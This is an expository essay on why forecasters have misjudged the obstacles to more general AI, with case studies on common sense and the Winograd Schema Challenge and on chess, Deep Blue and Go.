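# Why forecasters have so often misjudged what would block more general AI

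## What it means to predict an obstacle to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have had this ambition since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They thought ten people might make a significant advance in two months. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that the four were badly wrong, even though hardly anyone alive was better placed to judge.

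Researchers, philosophers, economists and professional forecasters have offered reasons why general AI has not arrived. Most of these reasons name something missing, such as common sense or enough data. Such a reason is also a prediction, because it implies that machines won't become more general until someone supplies what is missing. After enough years, people can check whether the prediction was right.

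### Generality and bottlenecks

General AI contrasts with narrow AI, which *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes as systems that do a single task or a small range of tasks, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. There is no agreed boundary between the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects many definitions of general AI. Under OpenAI's founding charter, the standard is most economically valuable work. Expert surveys often ask about a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. One research team scores models on ten domains of human cognition, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27 percent and the later GPT-5 57 percent.

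From here on, generality means the range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that one AI system can do well. It comes in degrees, so a system can become more general without anyone having to decide whether it is AGI.

A bottleneck, or obstacle, is the missing ability or scarce input that limits a system's generality at a given time, so that improving other things helps little. For example, more grammar lessons would not help a translator who has perfect grammar but knows only two hundred words. Once she learns more words, something else, perhaps ignorance of the subject, becomes the bottleneck. AI systems are similarly uneven, which makes it hard to judge how far they are from AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

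### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of obstacles

An obstacle forecast has the form "X will block progress until Y is invented". It doesn't need a date, unlike a forecast such as "human-level AI by 2040". Armstrong and colleagues separate the two kinds in their classification of AI predictions. Their example of a claim about obstacles is the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

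In practice, a forecast of when AI will arrive tends to imply a forecast of what is blocking it, and vice versa. Someone who predicts the date by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is assuming that computing power is the only thing missing, though they seldom say so. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists obstacles such as hierarchical planning (breaking "make a sandwich" into steps like "get some bread", and those into smaller steps). It says that language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text, have made no progress on any of them, and concludes that the arrival of AGI depends on how long each one takes to solve, which is hard to predict.

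Armstrong and colleagues would call those problems of insight, which need an idea nobody has had yet, as opposed to problems of grind, which work and money can solve on a fairly predictable schedule. Their example of an insight problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2014 despite a great deal of research. They asked how anyone would predict when a solution would come.

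Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), there were around 1,300 such public predictions by 2018, along with a series of surveys going back to 1972. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 dated predictions and found that they contradicted each other considerably. Over a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study's most quoted finding, that experts' dates look no different from non-experts', rests on an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. After the correction, most groups still tended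 to place AI 10 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues repeated the error in 2026.

The predicted dates also keep changing. After 2016, aggregate estimates gradually moved later. Then the median in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and the forecast on the site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than most. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the question about "full automation of labor" was 2116.

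Recent forecasting errors have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier questions) in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI benchmark and olympiad results that then occurred, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. It also found that, over all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts, taken together, "just right". AI Impacts concludes that AI date predictions are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but still fairly informative, which seems about fair.

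Forecasts of obstacles have received far less attention than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A rare exception is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9 percent. Neural networks (39.6), faster hardware (37.3) and large datasets (35.5), which together roughly describe how today's language models are built, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Almost a third chose "completely unknown" methods. But Müller and Bostrom included the question largely to get people thinking before they named a date, and they attached little significance to the particular options. The 2026 survey wave behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was the first in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert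 panel both when AGI will arrive and what will enable or block it.

### Four technical ideas

The oldest way to build an AI system is to write the knowledge down by hand. A programmer interviews an expert and turns the answers into rules ("if the order includes this processor, add that cable"), and the computer applies them. The "expert systems" of the 1980s worked like this. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites one called R1, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation using only the knowledge people had typed into it. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

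A neural network learns from data. It consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a parameter. Training starts with the parameters set more or less at random. The network receives an example and produces an output, then a procedure measures how far the output is from the right answer and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, though nobody has written a rule for it or can easily find one in the parameters. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, so any text can serve as training material without a person labeling it.

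Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. Its appeal is regularity. Over a wide range the error L falls as a power of the computation C,

L ≈ a · C^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each doubling of C multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, every doubling would trim about 3 percent. That sounds feeble until one sees how many doublings there have been: Sarma and colleagues put the growth in computation for the leading models at four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at fivefold a year a decade multiplies it almost ten million times. What the formula leaves out is which abilities appear as the error falls.

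Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts, without needing to give it the right answers. The score might reflect whether the system won a game or got a sum right, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" from seventy years of AI research is that general methods using ever more computing power keep outperforming solutions that experts craft for one domain, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) summarises it. The lesson is relevant here because so many forecasters predict that overcoming an obstacle will require something an expert would have to design.

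### Scoring an obstacle forecast

Judging a predicted obstacle to general AI mostly means answering five questions. Did somebody name the obstacle in advance? Did they propose a test for it? Has a machine since passed that test? If so, did the predicted remedy make the difference? What was still missing afterwards?

Muehlhauser recounts a rarely quoted forecast that Shannon made at a panel discussion in 1961. Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and language translation might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a machine, groups of components would do the work together, and no single component would have a job that anyone could describe.

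Shannon named the obstacle in advance. Forecasts should be judged by the words written at the time, because people unconsciously edit their memories of what they expected. Shannon attached no test, though, so someone has to derive one from what he wrote. Armstrong and colleagues show how with a harder case, the philosopher John Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible. The argument as it stands puts no limit on what a machine can do, but they use the intuition behind it to derive a checkable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. A claim derived this way should be no sillier or safer than its author meant. For Shannon, a fair test would be serviceable translation of ordinary text, which machines achieved some time ago.

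AI researchers mostly test systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare them. A model's score can overstate its ability, because the model may have seen the problems during training. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

Shannon was half right about the remedy. Neural networks spread each function over many parts, as he imagined, but they run on digital chips. Although those chips do far more sums in parallel than the machines of 1961, the decisive change was in the training more than in the type of computer. A program that only translates is still narrow, so nearly everything else that general AI requires was still missing.

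The answers add up to one of five verdicts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacle | Systems get past it without the remedy that the forecaster called necessary | "No program will read doctors' handwriting until it knows medicine." One trained only on pictures of handwriting reads it. |
| Missed obstacle | Something holds progress back that was on nobody's list | Forecasters of robot gardeners worry about eyesight; the robots stall for ten years over mud. |
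| Mistaken milestone | A narrow system does a task that people believed required general intelligence | "A machine that wins at crosswords will be able to think about anything." The winner can do only crosswords. |
| Right obstacle, wrong date or remedy | The named thing does hold systems back, but it gives way at another time or to another method | "Summarising a trial needs a theory of memory, fifty years off." Memory is the sticking point, and a new training method fixes it in six. |
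| Obstacle that held | Systems still cannot get past it | "No robot will tie this knot without a sense of touch." Thirty years on, none has. |

A false obstacle is hard to distinguish from a right obstacle with the wrong remedy, because in both cases the promised remedy never comes. The difference is whether the obstacle held systems back in the meantime. If researchers got past it by continuing and scaling up existing methods, it was a false obstacle. If improving everything else helped little until researchers found something new, the forecaster had the obstacle right. Deciding whether a method is new enough to count takes judgement, and judges differ. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42 percent of the assessments were true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

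### The seven cases and their bias

The seven cases are common sense, chess and Go, the economists' lists of work beyond automation, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, shortages of data and power, errors over long tasks, and learning on the job. Each qualifies because identifiable people made the forecast in writing and argued for it, and because there is evidence of what happened next. The cases were chosen to cover both missing abilities and scarce inputs, in old and current disputes. They are not a random sample, so a tally of the verdicts would be weak evidence of how often forecasters in general are wrong.

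The literature on AI forecasting tends to favor embarrassing predictions. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The quotation became a staple of AI history, though Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser notes that the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A less memorable forecast comes from a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists two years later, in which 42 percent of those who answered thought adult-level machine intelligence was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of one much-used collection of forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger had interviewed. Researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason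 to publish.

The same filter applies to predictions about obstacles. People like to retell the claim that a machine will never do something once a machine has done it, but they rarely quote somebody who correctly said in 1961 that translation would be difficult.

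## Common sense and knowledge of the world, 1960 to 2022

A year before Shannon's remark about translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that computers would not, in the foreseeable future, translate as well as a qualified person unless somebody corrected the result. His reason was that they lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. The lack of this knowledge, which came to be called common sense, became the obstacle to more general AI that people have named most often. Common sense here means the things everybody knows and hardly anybody writes down, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

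### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's example is the sentence "The box was in the pen." It comes from an imaginary children's story in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. In English, "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between these meanings because other languages generally use different words for them.

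Grammar can't show which sense of "pen" is meant, since both are nouns and either can follow "in the". Neighboring words aren't a reliable guide either. A program that picks the sense that goes best with "inkstand" will be right about "the pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "the inkstand was in the pen". A human reader decides by size, knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't mention these relative sizes, and no dictionary then available to a translation program contained them. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the right sense.

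Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel thought the surrounding words were enough only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues first suggested giving the machine that knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and in 1960 there was no serious proposal for making a machine draw the inferences a person would in the same circumstances.

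Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to build tools for human translators instead, because a person would have to check the output as long as some texts contained such sentences. He had no idea how often they occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might not contain one. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), his report that includes the argument as an appendix, describes partly mechanized translation of high quality as attainable in the near future. He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", because he expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, with a few percent staying out of reach.

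### Dreyfus's two claims

The RAND Corporation recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. According to Brey (2001), the connection came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. Dreyfus's report compared RAND's researchers to alchemists.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus applied Bar-Hillel's point about endless facts to betting on a horse. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results are usually enough, and a program that used only those might do better than the average gambler. But the race may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. A program that checks every fact that could matter will never finish. If it leaves some out in advance, it will sometimes miss the one that matters. It can't sample the remaining facts at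 random either, because somebody would first have to list them. Dreyfus thought people escape the problem because such facts stay at the fringe of consciousness, where they can attract attention without anyone checking each one.

He saw a similar trap in language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that has to settle all of them before it can settle any faces a circular task. People leave most meanings vague and make precise only the ones they need.

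Dreyfus drew two conclusions from this, which he didn't clearly distinguish. The narrower one was that a program can't cope with open-ended situations by applying explicit rules to an explicit list of facts. The broader one was that no digital computer can cope with them, because it accepts only discrete, unambiguous data. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and judged one of them, which included riddles, the translation of natural languages and the recognition of distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for digital computers. In his table, he entered "None" for the kind of program suited to that area. He put chess in another area, where he expected a little progress.

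He left open the possibility that a machine could one day do these things. He wrote that major progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. He approved of Shannon's idea of a computer in which no single component has a simple job. He also granted that a digital computer could, in principle, simulate any physical system that processes information. He set this aside because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

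The AI researchers Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously. Another, Papert (1968), ridiculed it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he chose as the best of Dreyfus's curious arguments the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Such ridicule left the problem of the goldenrod unsolved. Dreyfus expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and gave more weight to the body. He argued that people know what is relevant partly because they have bodies and needs and are already in the middle of a situation, which a list of facts can't replace.

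### Entering the knowledge by hand

Many AI researchers agreed that the knowledge was missing but thought they could supply it. In 1983 John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, called a better understanding of common-sense facts and methods "the key problem facing artificial intelligence". The largest attempt to solve it was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.

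In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out to fix the brittleness of expert systems, which failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Decades of work had convinced the team that machine learning and language understanding, though attractive alternatives, would not scale up "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge". People would therefore have to enter that knowledge first, over about ten years. This forecast paired an obstacle with a specific remedy, and it was more definite than Bar-Hillel's or Dreyfus's.

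The Cyc team took an encyclopedia article, encoded what it stated, and then wrote down what its author had assumed readers already knew. One of their examples, from McCarthy, has two sentences: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. For Cyc to infer the same, the team had to encode that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their rivals.

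In 1985 the team had to add dozens of new common-sense entries for each new encyclopedia article. It guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would drop to about one entry for every ten articles. It estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia, with some 30,000 articles, would take about 150 person-years. Lenat (1995) later gave some typical entries: people don't eat in their sleep; noses are usually visible and hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

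Cyc grew beyond what the encyclopedia estimate covered. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc did have paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because an old organizational chart showed them sitting side by side. But for each new customer the staff still interviewed experts and fed in documents, much as the builders of expert systems had done in the 1980s. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system was closed. The secrecy also makes it hard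 for outsiders to judge how much common sense Cyc had.

### A test made of pronouns

For half a century the argument went on without an agreed test. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed one in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. The best-known schema is about luggage:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large."

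In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. As with "The box was in the pen", readers find the right meaning because they know how containers work, and they usually don't notice that another meaning was possible.

Pairing the sentences was supposed to defeat statistical tricks. The examiners pick one sentence at random from each pair. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50 percent, the same as for tossing a coin. This holds for any clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes. Other rules exclude schemas in which that word itself gives away the answer. One about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is not allowed, because pills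 can't be pregnant. One about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast is not allowed either, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The designers thought a program would need knowledge and reasoning to solve a schema that met all these conditions.

Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas for the Winograd Schema Challenge, managed about three an hour. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall that the designers thought a system that passed would open the way to machines that could do things considered unique to human intelligence.

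The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, and the best got 58 percent right. The problems came from existing texts and lacked the paired design of proper schemas, because those were so hard to write. Most of the other entrants had entered by hand the knowledge that the published examples required, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones.

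A later experiment strongly supports Bar-Hillel's argument. A reasoning program that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84.2 percent of the standard schemas when a person put the sentences into logical form and supplied the background facts. It solved fewer than half when software processed the sentences. The program's reasoning was mostly good enough, but the rule-based approach was stuck on getting the knowledge into the machine.

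Then the scores rose within about two years. Kocijan and colleagues collected these results on a standard set of 273 sentences, on part of which people score about 92 percent:

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, a language model from Google, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
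| 2019 | RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, with extra training on thousands more such problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, with no extra training | 88.3% |

### How predicting text supplied the knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence of n words:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

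Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. These probabilities are enough to answer a Winograd question. A researcher writes the sentence twice, once with "the trophy" in place of "it" and once with "the suitcase", and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability.

Those probabilities come from training. Stories about packing, moving furniture and outgrown shoes are easier to predict if the parameters somehow reflect that large things don't fit into small ones. Hardly anyone writes that rule down, but people constantly write sentences that would be different if it were false. So ordinary text contains much of the knowledge that Lenat's team was typing in.

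It also avoids the problem of the eight chairs. Nobody has to store each fact separately, because the same parameters handle trophies, milk bottles and boxes in playpens. Weaver's N words on either side of a word are enough to determine its meaning in very many cases, provided the machine has first been trained on an enormous amount of other text.

Many researchers doubted that a model could learn common sense from text, and some still did after GPT-3. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example that if you push a table, an object lying on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked about this example the following year. One right answer is weak evidence of understanding, but it counts against LeCun's prediction.

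### Whether passing the test showed common sense

In February 2011, before anyone had come close to passing the challenge, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force ways to solve this narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 percent. Looking back, Kocijan and colleagues think the doubters were right and the challenge was a poor test of common sense.

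They argue in part that some schemas broke the rules. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The words "roof" and "repaired" often appear together, so a program can work out what "it" means without knowing anything about trees. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers that models had picked up from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

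WinoGrande, a much larger collection, was meant to repair the test. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, then used an algorithm to remove those that simple classifiers could solve from word associations. But the quality of the workers' sentences was uneven. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square", so the sentence already contains the answer. The algorithm also often removed only one sentence of a pair, leaving over half of the remaining problems without the matching sentence that protected against shortcuts. The best machine score rose from 79.1 to 91.3 percent in little more than a year, compared with 94 percent for people.

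These flaws don't fully explain the high scores. Even if the system that scored 90.1 percent got all 37 easy sentences right, it still solved 209 of the other 236, or 89 percent. Systems also reached 89 percent in 2019 on a separate set of schemas, on which people score about 96. Leaked answers can't explain that result, because the makers of the set had never released the answers. Kocijan and colleagues also acknowledge that the study by Elazar and colleagues looked at models with extra training for the task, so it provides little evidence about models like GPT-3.

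That difference seems to me the crux.

The system that first passed 90 percent had been trained on thousands of pronoun problems, and Hofstadter's warning fits it well. The challenge was a mistaken milestone for systems of that kind, because a narrow program did the task and general ability did not follow. The warning fits GPT-3 less well, since it had no extra training on pronouns and could also translate, summarize and answer questions.

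GPT-3 still made strange mistakes, such as failing on an example from a 1972 thesis about how children understand stories. Other models of the time could often pick the right noun but not the right explanation. The schemas also covered only part of common sense, and just one was about what people know of each other's beliefs. Kocijan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was little evidence that models consistently reasoned with common sense. They described robots' understanding of the world around them as extremely limited, which fits Dreyfus's point about bodies better than his point about digital computers.

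Since then the complaint has been mainly about reliability. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce plausible answers that are not necessarily correct, and that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine them with explicit knowledge and formal reasoning of the kind Cyc uses. The 2025 paper on trustworthy AI agrees that the models are still brittle, but considers Cyc too proprietary and complex to combine with them. Both papers may be right about trust, but the argument looks weak as a forecast about generality, because language models have become much more general since 2022 without a hand-built store of common sense. The older tests can't show how brittle the models of 2025 and 2026 still are, because scores were already so close to the human level by 2021 that they had little room to improve.

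### Judging Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus

Bar-Hillel was right that translation programs lacked knowledge of the world, and for decades better grammars and faster computers did not make up for it. In German, a shovel is feminine and a rake is masculine, so a program that translates "it" in a sentence about both has to work out which one the writer meant. As late as 2021, Emelin and Sennrich found that translation systems handled such sentences badly. His prediction about "the foreseeable future" therefore held for about sixty years, but he was wrong to rule out every "imaginable" program. He assumed that somebody would have to compile an encyclopedia of this knowledge, and did not consider that a machine might extract most of it from text that people had written for other reasons.

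Dreyfus's claims should be judged separately. He was largely right about programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. The Cyc project tested that approach for forty years, with more money and patience than anyone else has given it, and the rule-based entrants of 2016 scored no better than chance.

Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Language models run on digital chips, take in text as discrete symbols, and translate it well. Nobody had to invent the different kind of computer he thought necessary, so this part of his forecast was a false obstacle. A sympathetic reader could reply that the inside of a neural network looks more like Shannon's imagined machine than like anything Newell and Simon wrote, and that Dreyfus listed translation among the skills people learn from examples. But he had considered running a brain-like system on a digital computer, and dismissed the idea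 because nobody knew the brain's equations. Researchers never needed those equations, because they simulated a far simpler network and found its settings through training.

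## Chess and Go, the games that were supposed to need general intelligence

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus named something that machines lacked, whereas many early AI researchers named a task, champion-level chess, and expected a machine that could do it to be well on the way to doing everything else. When a computer won at chess and broader ability didn't follow, people moved the expectation to Go. Computers now beat the best human players at both games, but the first programs to do so could each play only one game.

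### Chess as the core of intelligence

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America that he had prepared with Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence they offered, which they admitted was thin. One program had learned to tell an O from an A, another could find proofs in logic, and several knew "the rudiments of chess".

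Simon added that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date. The hope rested partly on chess. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else. The history adds that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

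Chess players were harder to convince. One of them recalled, in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, reading about the RAND chess program behind the forecast and laughing at it. In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish champion, bet AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500, more than half his annual salary, that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. According to his account in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he won, and then won another bet covering five more years.

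Simon and Newell expected mastery of chess soon and general ability some time later, but Douglas Hofstadter expected general ability to come first. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

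### Combinatorial explosion

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. If a typical position has b legal moves, looking d moves ahead produces about b^d positions. This rapid growth is called a combinatorial explosion. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) uses averages of 35 legal moves for chess and 200 for Go. The times in the table assume a computer that examines 200 million positions a second, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

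| Moves ahead | Chess positions | Time | Go positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | under 0.01 seconds | 1.6 billion | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds | 64 trillion | 4 days |
| 14 | 4 × 10²¹ | 660,000 years | 1.6 × 10³² | 26 million billion years |

A chess program cannot feasibly play perfectly by looking ahead to the end of the game. Claude Shannon calculated in 1949 that it would have to examine about 10^120 games.

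The mathematician James Lighthill thought the same problem obstructed AI as a whole. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's opinion of the field, which he formed over two months. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he blamed AI's disappointments on a general failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose program would need a large store of knowledge, and the number of ways to combine the items grows much faster than the store. For example, ten facts make 120 groups of three, and a thousand facts make 166 million. Faster computers would help little, because the number of combinations would soon outgrow the added speed. According to Lighthill, programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject.

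Lighthill used chess to test his view against the more hopeful ones. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. He credited even that to the people who had designed the formula for judging positions, since the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Researchers at the time did not consider learning programs applicable to chess. Lighthill also reported that most people who had studied general problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect a highly general system, able to learn and to handle a large store of knowledge, before the year 2000. His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

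### How Deep Blue won

Many early chess programmers agreed with Lighthill that judgment mattered most. They wanted programs to examine only the lines of play that a person would find meaningful. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that this approach dominated until the late 1970s and never got past the level of an average tournament player. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins of Northwestern University succeeded with a program that examined every move. When they ran it on a supercomputer, it won a tournament against players two classes above their estimate of its level. Later measurements showed that looking one move further ahead added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version.

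Deep Blue took this approach much further. It usually looked 12 moves ahead, and much deeper in selected lines. At 38 legal moves per position, a 12-move search would cover about 10^19 positions, far too many even for Deep Blue's 480 special-purpose chips. An old shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made the search feasible. Suppose the program has calculated that move A leads to an advantage, and then finds one reply to move B that gives the opponent at least a draw. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A. This pruning reduces the effective number of choices per move to about its square root, which in Hsu's example leaves roughly 4 billion positions, or 20 seconds of work.

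At the end of each line of moves, Deep Blue scored the position with a formula. The formula counted a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, and so on, then added points for positional factors that the program's builders had chosen with grandmasters' help. Hsu thought it probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur would. But Deep Blue applied it to 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimated that its opponent, the world champion Garry Kasparov, considered two a second. Deep Blue won their six-game match in 1997.

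Simon and Newell's date was thirty years too early. Hofstadter's prediction clearly mistook chess for a milestone of general intelligence, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Ernest Davis, who later wrote most of the Winograd schemas, had already declared the prediction disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue knew little even about chess. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or "What is checkmate?"

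### Why the same method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Go has many more legal moves than chess, as the table shows, but pruning and faster chips could have made up for some of that. Scoring the positions was harder. No stone has a fixed value, as a chess piece roughly does, because its value depends on whether its group will survive. That may not become clear for dozens of moves, and one well-placed stone can change who controls a large area. Programmers had no formula that was quick to compute and could judge positions even as well as a middling amateur.

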